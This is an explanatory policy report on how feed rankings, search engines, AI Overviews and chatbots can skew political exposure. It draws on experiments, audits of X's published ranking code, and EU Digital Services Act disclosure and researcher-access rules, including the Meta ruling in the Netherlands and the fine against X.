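Google's AI Overviews are short summaries that appear above the ordinary results, and chatbots such as ChatGPT often answer without a list of results. The exposure formula based on rank is of little use for these formats. Political skew can enter through the sources the system uses, how it frames them, and whether it answers or refuses.

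AI summaries in search results can change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants saw mock results pages on a publicly debated issue, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary shifted their attitudes and policy support towards its position. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. The experiment did not measure votes.

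*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026. Nearly 30% of the sites cited in Google's AI summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. An audit of Google's ranking therefore cannot replace an audit of its summaries.

Studies differ on the political leaning of the sources that AI answers cite. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared AI answers with ordinary search results, using 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025, and found that the AI answers cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. But *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that left-leaning outlets made up 26.3% of the news citations from Google's models and 14.5% of those from OpenAI's, while right-leaning outlets made up less than 1% for both.

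The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. An AI system could cite fewer left-leaning outlets than ordinary search does and still cite far more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones. The studies also tested different products and queries, so they do not establish a general political lean.

Results from one country may not hold in another. In Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that 57% of an AI service's classifiable news citations went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, although the population overall was close to the centre. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The AI company does not necessarily cause such gaps, since publishers can use technical settings to keep their pages out of some AI answers.

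A summary of balanced sources can still be slanted. Before AI Overviews existed, *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that the short extracts under Google's links were generally more partisan than the pages they came from. AI summaries leave more room for slant because the system writes the text itself. Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers differed less from one another than ordinary search results did in every category of information.

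Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews appeared for 7.5% of queries about politics, compared with 13.7% of all queries. Such caution creates a skew if it applies unequally to each side, as when a chatbot lists one candidate's weaknesses but declines to list the opponent's, even if its answers are accurate. Damião and colleagues found that refusal rates for ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot varied considerably between countries. They collected only about 200 chatbot answers, in 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

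A company's decision to start giving AI answers on a topic can be politically sensitive. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share of Covid queries that received an AI Overview rose from 1% to 66%. They connect this with President Trump's reversal of the previous government's policy on Covid misinformation. But Google was quickly expanding AI Overviews across all topics in that period, and from 7 countries to 229, so the timing alone does not show a political motive.

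### Voting advice: the Dutch test

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters with parties. According to the authority's *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%.

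Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that 30% of the chatbots' recommendations went to the right-wing PVV and 25% to the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots favored these two parties over the rest, so a test that compared only left and right might have found them nearly balanced. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), the chatbots almost never recommended parties such as the Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, even to voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly.

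This is stronger evidence of skew than a count of mentions because it compares each recommendation with the voter's own positions. A chatbot that recommends the PVV to a voter whose positions match the CDA's is wrong, regardless of how often each party should be recommended overall. The comparison is imperfect because the makers of a voting tool choose its questions and how to weigh them. But no reasonable choice of questions would explain why the chatbots hardly ever ranked a perfectly matching party first. The companies have since replaced their models, so the percentages may no longer hold.

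### Slanted answers and wrong answers

A chatbot that gives the wrong voter registration deadline can stop people from voting, but this factual error is a political skew only if it affects one side more, for instance if the wrong deadlines are mostly for districts that support one party. Anyone can check a deadline against an official source, but checking for slant requires a baseline that people can dispute.

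General accuracy figures don't measure political leaning. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The sources contradicted the claim or each other for 4.1% of claims and did not address the claim for 7%. A system could avoid all these errors and still present facts that favor one side.

### Do the same laws apply?

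In the EU, the DSA places largely the same extra duties on very large search engines as on very large platforms. They must undergo independent audits, give data to vetted researchers, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the law already covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

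The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with this designation, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA's risk duties cover. The Commission designated it on the basis of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If it does not, a voter could ask the same question twice and get one answer that the duties cover and one that they don't, depending on whether ChatGPT searched the web. These extra duties do not apply to chatbots that the Commission has not designated.

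The United States imposes no equivalent duty on feeds, search engines or chatbots. The FTC has proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, and federal purchasing rules address political neutrality in the AI systems that agencies buy, but neither requires a search engine to test its results for political skew.

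## Which changes to a ranking reduce political skew?

Of the changes researchers have tested on real feeds, switching to a chronological feed has the clearest evidence on the balance between left and right, and on X the effect was small. Experiments with newer rankings mostly measured hostility between parties, time spent on the platform or satisfaction. Limiting each side's exposure would change the balance directly, but the case for it is based on calculations, not field tests with political posts.

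### A chronological feed

A chronological feed doesn't use predicted reactions or weights, so the company has fewer ways to introduce a skew. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 31.3% of the political posts in participants' chronological feeds on X and 34.2% in their algorithmic feeds. The conservative share was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic feed for Democrats, and 52.4% and 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Most people would therefore still see mainly their own side after switching to a chronological feed.

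Switching to a chronological feed does not remove the advantage of accounts that post often or undo the follows that the algorithm has already prompted. People also tend to use a chronological feed less. Among participants who began the experiment with a chronological feed, 77% of those who kept it used X at least as much as before, compared with 82% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but Szymielewicz reports that few users choose it and many who try it switch back. This is only weak evidence that people want engagement-based ranking, because the alternatives are often hard to find and poorly designed.

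### Limits on exposure

An exposure limit changes the order of posts but not the platform's relevance scores. Suppose a feed has two posts from side A and two from side B, with these scores: A1 0.90, B1 0.80, B2 0.75 and A2 0.60. Sorting by score puts them in that order and gives side A 55.9% of the exposure.

No single order splits the exposure equally. The four positions are worth 2.56 in total, so each side would need two positions worth 1.28. The closest pairs are the first and fourth (1.43) and the second and third (1.13). But the platform can reach equality on average by alternating between two orders. To see what this costs, multiply each post's relevance by the exposure of its position and add up the results:

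0.90 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.631 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.431 = 2.038

| Order | A's exposure | B's exposure | Position-weighted relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, B2, A2 | 1.43 | 1.13 | 2.038 |
| B1, A1, A2, B2 | 1.13 | 1.43 | 1.991 |
| Average | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.014 |

Alternating reduces relevance by about 1.2%. Singh and Joachims's method would find a mix of orders that loses less. First, a linear programme, a standard optimisation technique, sets each post's chance of taking each position to maximise expected relevance while meeting the exposure condition. A second step turns these chances into complete orders and calculates how often to show each one. In this example, the platform would show A1, B1, B2, A2 59% of the time and B1, A1, B2, A2 41% of the time. The loss of relevance falls to 0.7% because the weakest post, A2, never moves above B2.

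The same method works for other baselines. If A wrote 60% of the available posts and the target were 60% of the exposure, the platform would have to move A's posts up instead, with a loss of about 0.9%.

These losses are small because the two sides' posts are almost equally relevant. If B's posts scored only 0.20 and 0.10, the loss from equal exposure would be at least 13.5%, and the top post in a user's feed would regularly be one that hardly anyone wants.

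Another weakness is that the ranking is balanced only on average, so each visit still favours one side. *Learning to Re-rank with Constrained Meta-Optimal Transport* (2023) notes that a platform could also meet such a condition over time, such as by showing certain groups at weekends. This would work poorly for politics, since someone who opens the app only on weekdays would never see the correction. Choosing the order at random for each visit avoids this problem.

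### Diversity rules

A diversity rule sets what a list must contain. Singh and Joachims describe earlier work that required a minimum share from a group in the first ten results, the first twenty and so on. For the four posts, such a rule might require one post from each side in the top two and two from each in the top four. The original order already meets this rule, although side A gets 55.9% of the exposure. The rule is looser than an exposure limit, but it applies to the list shown on every visit.

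*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes "population-representative feeds", which would show opinions in proportion to how common they are among a platform's users. These feeds would show more of the widely held views that few people post about, and would weaken the advantage of prolific accounts. The platform would first have to estimate the opinions of people who rarely post.

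Stray and colleagues tested two rankings in their experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. One added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied political leanings, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but did not improve participants' knowledge of the news. The other replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as posts in which a liberal takes a conservative position, and alternated between left-leaning and right-leaning posts. Its effect on polarisation was not statistically significant. Participants reported worse experiences with both rankings, perhaps because the new posts displaced ones from accounts they had chosen to follow.

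### Bridging

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of, much as X selects its Community Notes. For one of the rankings in the same experiment, called Diverse Approval, a language model estimated how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The post's bridging score was the lower of the two:

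bridging score = the lower of (Democratic score, Republican score)

A post that scores 5 with Democrats and 2 with Republicans gets the lower score, 2, while a post that scores 3 and 4 gets 3. Both average 3.5, but only the second met the minimum of 3 that Stray and colleagues set. Their software replaced the political posts in a feed with posts that met this minimum.

Diverse Approval had no statistically significant effect on polarisation, and it reduced the time people spent on X. The researchers did not systematically check the model's guesses about what Democrats and Republicans would like.

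Two other versions ranked posts by their language instead of their likely audience. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and had no significant effect on polarisation. The other also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content, and polarisation fell by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that moving content down caused the reduction.

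Bridging could reduce a skew towards parties that benefit from conflict, but it would also give more exposure to parties whose posts appeal to the other side's voters and less to parties that speak mainly for an unpopular minority.

### Demoting hostile posts

Showing people more posts from the other side does not reliably make them like that side more. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) cite one field experiment in which this exposure reduced polarisation and another in which polarisation increased. In a study that *Science* published in 2025, they targeted hostile content instead.

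A language model checked each political post on X for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased treatment of politicised facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. They made up about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds and 10.6% of all posts. A browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

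The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but these effects had gone by the final survey.

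Piccardi and colleagues found similar effects for Democrats and Republicans, but this doesn't show that the demotion affected both sides' posts equally. On Twitter, Efstratiou and colleagues found that 30% of posts on the right and 22% on the left were agitating. At those rates, if each side published 1,000 posts and a platform hid all the agitating ones, 700 posts from the right and 780 from the left would remain, and the right's share would fall from 50% to 47%. This would reduce the skew in a feed that already favoured the right, but create one in a balanced feed.

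### Ranking by what users say they want

People do not always want more of what they click on. A platform can ask users whether they want to see posts like the ones in their feed, train a model to predict the answers, and give those predictions more weight than predicted clicks.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, simulated such a ranking. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from the algorithmic and chronological timelines of 806 Twitter users. Each user rated the roughly twenty tweets without knowing which timeline they came from. The researchers scored a tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it. They then built a third timeline for each user from the ten highest-scoring tweets.

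Twitter's algorithm chose tweets that were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological timeline. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological timeline. The timeline ranked by users' stated preferences was less partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

It also showed people fewer tweets from their opponents, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A ranking like this could make people happier with a more one-sided feed. Milli and colleagues avoided this in a variant that ranked the less hostile tweet higher when people wanted two tweets equally. But they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might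 get different results.

Users could also state their preferences as general values. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that re-ranks feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

### Outside ranking providers

A law or a company could let users replace the platform's ranking instead of improving it. The platform would send candidate posts to a provider the user has chosen, and the provider would send back a ranking. Cheng and colleagues suggest a library of audited, open-source algorithms that users could adjust and compare side by side. Szymielewicz's organisation, Panoptykon, campaigned in 2021 for the DSA to require the largest platforms to accept outside recommender systems.

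The browser extensions in these experiments show that re-ranking a feed from outside the platform is technically feasible. The server that Stray and colleagues used had to return each new ranking within half a second, and did so more than 95% of the time. But it received only the first few dozen posts that the platform had selected. An outside provider with the same access could reorder a skewed selection but could not add posts that the platform had left out, unless it had its own supply.

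Letting users choose which provider ranks their feed would make it harder for one owner to skew everyone's feed. It would not necessarily balance what each person sees, since people could choose providers that share their politics.

### What the experiments measured

| Test | Change to the feed | Did it measure political balance? | Other main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological | Yes, the shares of conservative and liberal posts | Opinions, use of X |
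| Milli and colleagues | Simulated ranking by stated preferences | Partly: the reader's own side against the other side | Hostility, emotions, satisfaction |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | No | Warmth towards the other party, emotions, use of X |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | No | Polarisation, time spent, experiences |

Milli and colleagues measured partisanship by how far a tweet was from the centre, in either direction. If an algorithm replaced every far-left tweet with a far-right one, this score would not change.

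Stray and colleagues found an encouraging but modest reduction in hostility. Across all five of their rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They found no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The reduction in hostility might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians would then have a reason to post differently.

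The experiments also provide some evidence that a less divisive feed need not lose users. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in use. Even so, a company that earns money from advertising has reason to worry about small losses across hundreds of millions of users.

### Gaming and false balance

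Any rule that rewards a particular kind of post gives people a reason to imitate that kind of post. Under an exposure limit, A's supporters could set up accounts that look like B's and publish weak or embarrassing posts, which the platform would promote as part of B's share. If a bridging system relied on real users' approval, a campaign could create fake opposing accounts to approve its posts. Cheng and colleagues propose combining account reputation, unusual activity and network analysis to detect artificial engagement. These methods would help, but platforms already struggle with coordinated accounts.

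Balance is also a bad goal for questions of fact. If one side says a vaccine works and the other wrongly says it doesn't, equal exposure shows the false claim as much as the true one. A platform could avoid this by demoting false claims first and then balancing the parties' remaining posts. But if one party had more posts demoted, each of its remaining posts would need extra exposure to make up the difference, and the other party could reasonably call that a reward for spreading falsehoods.

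Somebody also has to decide which claims are false and which news sources deserve a higher ranking. Szymielewicz supports giving credible outlets more prominence on political topics but thinks the criteria must be transparent and open to challenge.

### Testing a feed against a reference rule

A regulator could let the platform choose its algorithm and check only how far the resulting feed differs from a reference feed. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) presents a statistical test for comparing feeds. One of its examples is a rule that left-leaning and right-leaning users should get similar medical advice about Covid-19. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) adapts the test to compare a user's actual feed with a baseline, such as a chronological feed or a random selection of posts from the accounts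 the user follows. The auditor doesn't need the platform's code or real users' data.

1. The auditor chooses a set of user profiles, which can be invented.
2. For each profile, the platform produces one feed with its own algorithm and one with the reference rule.
3. The auditor estimates a statistical model of each feed, for example the average political leaning of its posts and how widely they vary.
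4. The platform fails if the two estimates differ by more than a threshold for any profile.

If the auditor looks only at average leaning, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the platform fails when:

difference in average leaning > spread × √(2c ÷ number of posts in each feed)

The spread is the standard deviation of the posts' leanings, and c depends on the risk of wrongly failing a platform that the auditor accepts. For a 5% risk, c is 3.84. With 50 posts per feed and a spread of 0.5, the platform fails if the averages differ by more than 0.20. With 200 posts, the limit falls to 0.10. If the auditor tests 100 profiles and wants to keep the total risk of wrongly failing the platform at about 5%, c rises to 12.1 and the limit for 50 posts becomes 0.35. An auditor who tests more profiles must therefore tolerate a larger skew in each one, unless the feeds are longer.

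Cen and Shah prove that if two long feeds pass, even the "most gullible user", whose decisions depend most on what they read, would decide in much the same way after seeing either one. They also show that a platform can sometimes pass without losing revenue by making its feeds more varied. In the example, increasing the spread from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the limit from 0.20 to 0.31. The higher limit encourages diversity, but it also lets a platform keep a larger lean by adding extreme posts from both sides. The proofs assume that the posts in a feed are independent, but they aren't in a system like X's, which holds back repeated posts by the same author.

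Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, also object that a platform could behave well only while the auditor is testing it. Hostile users could create accounts that mislead the auditor, and a standard built around an unrealistically gullible person could cause too many false alarms. They propose tracking the average influence on many users over time, which would be harder to evade, though the average could hide a strong skew affecting a small group.

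Both approaches also depend heavily on the reference feed. If a user follows only one party, an equally one-sided feed would pass Cen and colleagues' test, and a platform that added posts from the other side could fail.

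## What must platforms disclose to users and researchers?

In the EU, users of a large platform can read a general description of how its feed ranks posts, switch to a feed that does not use their profile, and get reasons if the platform demotes one of their posts for breaking a rule. None of this would show users whether the feed favours a party. Researchers can ask for much more under the DSA, including internal records of what people saw. But X received the first DSA fine, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted data that was already public. The United Kingdom and the United States give researchers much weaker rights.

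### The main ranking parameters

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these include the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what a user sees. Platforms must also explain why some parameters matter more than others.

Platforms do not have to publish the numerical weights they use for ranking, although these can determine which side gains. In the budget vote example, cutting the reply weight from 15 to 5 would change which post ranked first, but the platform could truthfully say under either weight that replies count for more than likes.

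Platforms seem to have done little more than the law demands. In the doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) studied the audit and risk reports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and concluded that the companies were converging on minimal compliance. Facebook's page on the main parameters behind its notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025.

In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, Budzinski and Karg (2022) name ideological bias as a risk of search and recommender systems and observe that the DSA responds mainly with transparency obligations. A description of a platform's ranking parameters can help expose bias only if someone tests it. If a company writes that political views play no part in its ranking, researchers at least have a specific claim to check.

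### Reasons for a demotion

Under Article 17, a platform must tell the author when it removes or demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how the author can challenge the decision. Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to the Commission's public database.

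Article 17 helps people who suspect a shadowban, but it does not cover ordinary ranking. If X ranks a post low because its model predicts that few people will like it, X has not enforced a rule against the post and owes the author no explanation. A platform could also argue that it owes no explanation for demoting posts it allows but considers low quality.

Even a complete set of statements would not settle a dispute about bias. Someone who worked out each author's politics could use the statements to count how many posts the platform demoted on each side, but not to tell how many demotions were mistakes or how many violations the software missed. That would require reviewing the posts themselves, including those the platform left alone.

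### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Companies usually meet this requirement with a chronological feed, but a list of the most-liked posts in the country would also qualify, and it would favour whichever party's supporters like posts the most.

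A feed without profiling removes the effect of personalisation but not necessarily a boost that the platform gives to one side in everybody's feed.

The first court ruling on this choice came from the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta in September 2025, a few weeks before a parliamentary election. As Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design*, the organisation complained that the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram were hard to find and did not last. The apps switched back to the profiled feed when a user reopened them or moved to another section.

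On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had breached Article 38 and Article 27(3), which requires platforms to make the choice between feeds easy to reach. Article 27(3) does not explicitly require a user's choice to persist, but the court interpreted it that way. It reasoned that users who move between parts of an app have not deliberately gone back to a profiled feed, and that having to choose again every time would wear them down. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find for users in the Netherlands. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

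Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election on 29 October. Fabbri points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to change anything. Meta ended up needing about three months. The election had made the case urgent, but on 28 October, the day before the vote, the Court of Appeal suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta changed its apps for about 96% of users on 6 January 2026, and the rest had to wait until at least mid-March.

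On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of noncompliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small arrow beside the words "For You" made the other feed too hard to find.

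By then, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA and was mainly contesting whether the case was urgent. It still disagrees with the finding and told the court it would dispute it in full proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but not their findings of fact. The order is provisional and applies only in the Netherlands, though other courts and the European Commission could follow its reasoning.

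Bits of Freedom did not have to show that Meta's feeds favoured a party, and the ruling does not require any feed to be balanced. The ruling probably does little about the effects of a political skew, since switching off the algorithm did not change opinions in the 2023 experiment on X. However, the Dutch change could help show whether people avoid non-profiled feeds because they dislike them or because the feeds are inconvenient. Records from Dutch users after January 2026 would show how many people keep a non-profiled feed when it no longer switches itself off. The Commission does not seem to have this information, since in August 2025 it advertised for outside experts to study, among other things, how often users change these settings.

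### What X's code can and cannot show

Source code can reveal more than a description in plain language, and X has published more of it than other social networks. On 20 January 2026 it released the code behind its current "For You" feed, which uses a version of Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that X left out the weights given to each reaction, the trained model's internal parameters, and its training data. heise concludes that without these, outsiders cannot check whether X systematically favours certain political content.

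An example shows why the trained model matters even to someone who knows the weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15, and two posts from opposite sides each have a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If the model predicts this correctly, both posts get the same score:

0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.20

Now suppose the model has learned to underestimate replies to side B and predicts 0.8% for its post:

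0.05 × 1 + 0.008 × 15 = 0.17

Side B's post now scores 15% lower, although X's engineers wrote nothing about politics and apply the same weights to both sides. The fault could come from the training data, in which case nobody could find it by reading the code. For instance, X might have trained the model on data from a period when organised groups were reporting side B's posts in large numbers.

Published code can also omit the settings that the live system uses. *A Code-Level Audit of X* examined an older version of X's code, which X had updated in September 2025. The audit traced each decision in the finished timeline back through roughly 615,000 lines and found 13 points where running code depended on something X had not published. X had left all 30 ranking weights in that version at zero, to be replaced by other values in the live system. With the weights at zero, the code would give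 every post the same score.

Readers can also mistake old code for current practice. If an author had a blue checkmark, the 2023 versions of the code multiplied a post's score by four for the author's followers and by two for everyone else. This could favor one political side if its supporters bought more checkmarks. By September 2025, X had removed these multipliers or left them in code that no longer runs. The ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, but readers cannot tell from the code whether that raises or lowers a post's score.

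The most relevant finding for political bias was that Grok labels each post as left, right or neutral if X switches the feature on. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only to track statistics, and the audit found no published filter or ranking step that used it. But the software can record how many left, right and neutral posts it showed each user. This recording is off by default in the published code, and outsiders do not know whether X has turned it on.

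Such records would come close to the measurement that researchers have been trying to reconstruct with artificial accounts. They would still depend on Grok's definitions of left and right, which X has not published. Auditors would also need the labels X originally stored, because a language model can answer the same question differently when it is run again.

X has since released more of its current system, as the table shows.

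| Release | What X added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The structure of the Grok-based ranking | Weights, trained model, training data |
| May 2026 | A version that people can run, with a small trained model | Weights, full-size trained model, training data |
| August 2026 | Weights, more filters and ranking details | Live trained model, some prompts and thresholds |

X describes the small model in its May documentation as a two-layer miniature of the kind of model that ranks the real feed. It lets outsiders see the steps in operation, but a political lean in its results would be weak evidence about the full-size model. The August additions are more useful. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that they made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. An anonymous guide, *What's missing*, lists the gaps that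 remained, including several thresholds that X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99.

After years of guesswork, researchers can now check whether the published weights favor replies or other reactions that one political side attracts more often. According to the code-level audit, documentation from 2023 implied that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and 150 times as much if the post's author engaged with the reply. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the live feed uses the published version. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the older code repository received only two substantial updates in more than two years.

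In August X also announced a tool that lets people who have posted at least ten times in a month download a file showing whether X has applied labels to their account or posts. Researchers can't detect bias from one person's file, but if many volunteers from both sides donated theirs, researchers could compare how often X labels each side. They would still have to judge whether the labels were correct.

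A direct check would be to run the swap test for party labels on the live model. The code-level audit proposes a similar test for the blue checkmark. Only X can currently run such a test on the live model, unless a regulator orders it to let researchers do so.

### Public data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data anyone can already see on a platform, such as posts, likes and view counts. Researchers need this data in bulk, and in real time where technically possible. They may work at a university or a non-profit organisation, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They may use it only to study systemic risks in the EU.

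Ye and colleagues' audit of X lacked a baseline count of the posts each side published. Researchers with full access to public posts could make that count for a European election, but they still would not know who had seen each post.

Platforms handle these applications themselves, so they can delay or refuse them. Many have also banned scraping (the automated collection of data from web pages) in their terms of service. *Regulating high-reach AI*, a 2024 article on the DSA's transparency rules, describes how such terms hampered independent research before the DSA.

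### Internal data for vetted researchers

The second route covers data that a platform does not publish. The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a detailed regulation that supplements the DSA. It adopted the act in July 2025, and the act took effect on 29 October. The act's examples of data that researchers can request include individual users' exposure to content, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of a platform's tests of new features on some of its users.

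All three matter for political bias. Twitter's 2022 study relied on an internal test of this kind, and a vetted researcher could ask another platform for the results of a similar one. Researchers could also request viewing times, the main data missing from the TikTok audit of the 2024 US election. That audit would not qualify for access because Article 40 covers only risks in the EU, but a similar study of a German election would.

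An application goes through these stages:

1. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA. This can be the authority in the researcher's own country, which makes an initial assessment.
2. The authority in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters decides. For X, Meta, TikTok and Google this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. If the authority approves, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies the data and how the researcher will get access.
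4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and must suggest another way to provide the data or other data that would serve the purpose. The authority then has 15 days to decide.

To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data for the project and can keep it secure, and must promise to publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks or the measures a platform takes against them. A proposal only to find out whether Instagram leans left could be rejected, so applicants would do better to study whether its ranking harms elections or civic discourse, both of which the DSA lists as areas of systemic risk.

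A platform can object to a data request only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Ranking weights are an obvious thing to claim as a trade secret, but X has made that claim harder for itself by publishing its weights.

Privacy is a more serious difficulty because a record of which political posts someone saw can reveal their opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The authority can require researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment without copying it. Researchers can often avoid the problem by asking for totals. To compare parties' exposure, for example, they need to know how often the feed showed each party's posts and in what positions, but not who saw them.

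Totals would not explain a skew, however, so the code-level audit recommends asking X for the live settings, the instructions and definitions that Grok uses for its labels, and a sample of the stored labels. The DSA does not specify whether researchers can obtain source code. Regulators can go further and order a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender system. The law firm Freshfields warns in *DSA decoded 10* that technical documents about machine-learning systems are often hard to understand on their own, so researchers may need such explanations too.

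The procedure suits research after an election better than monitoring during one, because approval can take months and a ranking may have changed several times by then. A researcher who wants to study a scheduled election should apply long before the campaign and ask the platform to keep the relevant records.

### The fine against X and what followed

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. Bellissens (2026) sets out the three grounds in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*:

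- X sold its blue checkmark to anyone who paid, without verifying who they were, which misled users.
- Its public archive of advertisements was hard to search and contained incorrect information.
- It prevented researchers from collecting data independently and put obstacles in the way of those who applied for access.

None of these grounds concerns the ranking of political posts, and the fine is not a finding that X favours one side. A separate inquiry into X's recommender system, which the Commission extended in January 2026, is still open. But the third ground matters for claims of bias, because outsiders cannot prove or disprove them without collecting enough data.

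In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems with the archive and researcher access. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping. X has six months to make the changes. An external auditor will then assess them, and X must carry out any recommendations.

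In June, the European Board for Digital Services, the joint body of the national authorities, advised that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway but clarified several points that X must take into account. The first real evidence of better access will therefore come no earlier than January 2027.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support the company. Brett Shumate, a Justice Department official, accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that are not present in its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X has an establishment in Ireland, so he presumably meant the American companies that own it. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU has a sovereign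 right to make laws that protect its citizens.

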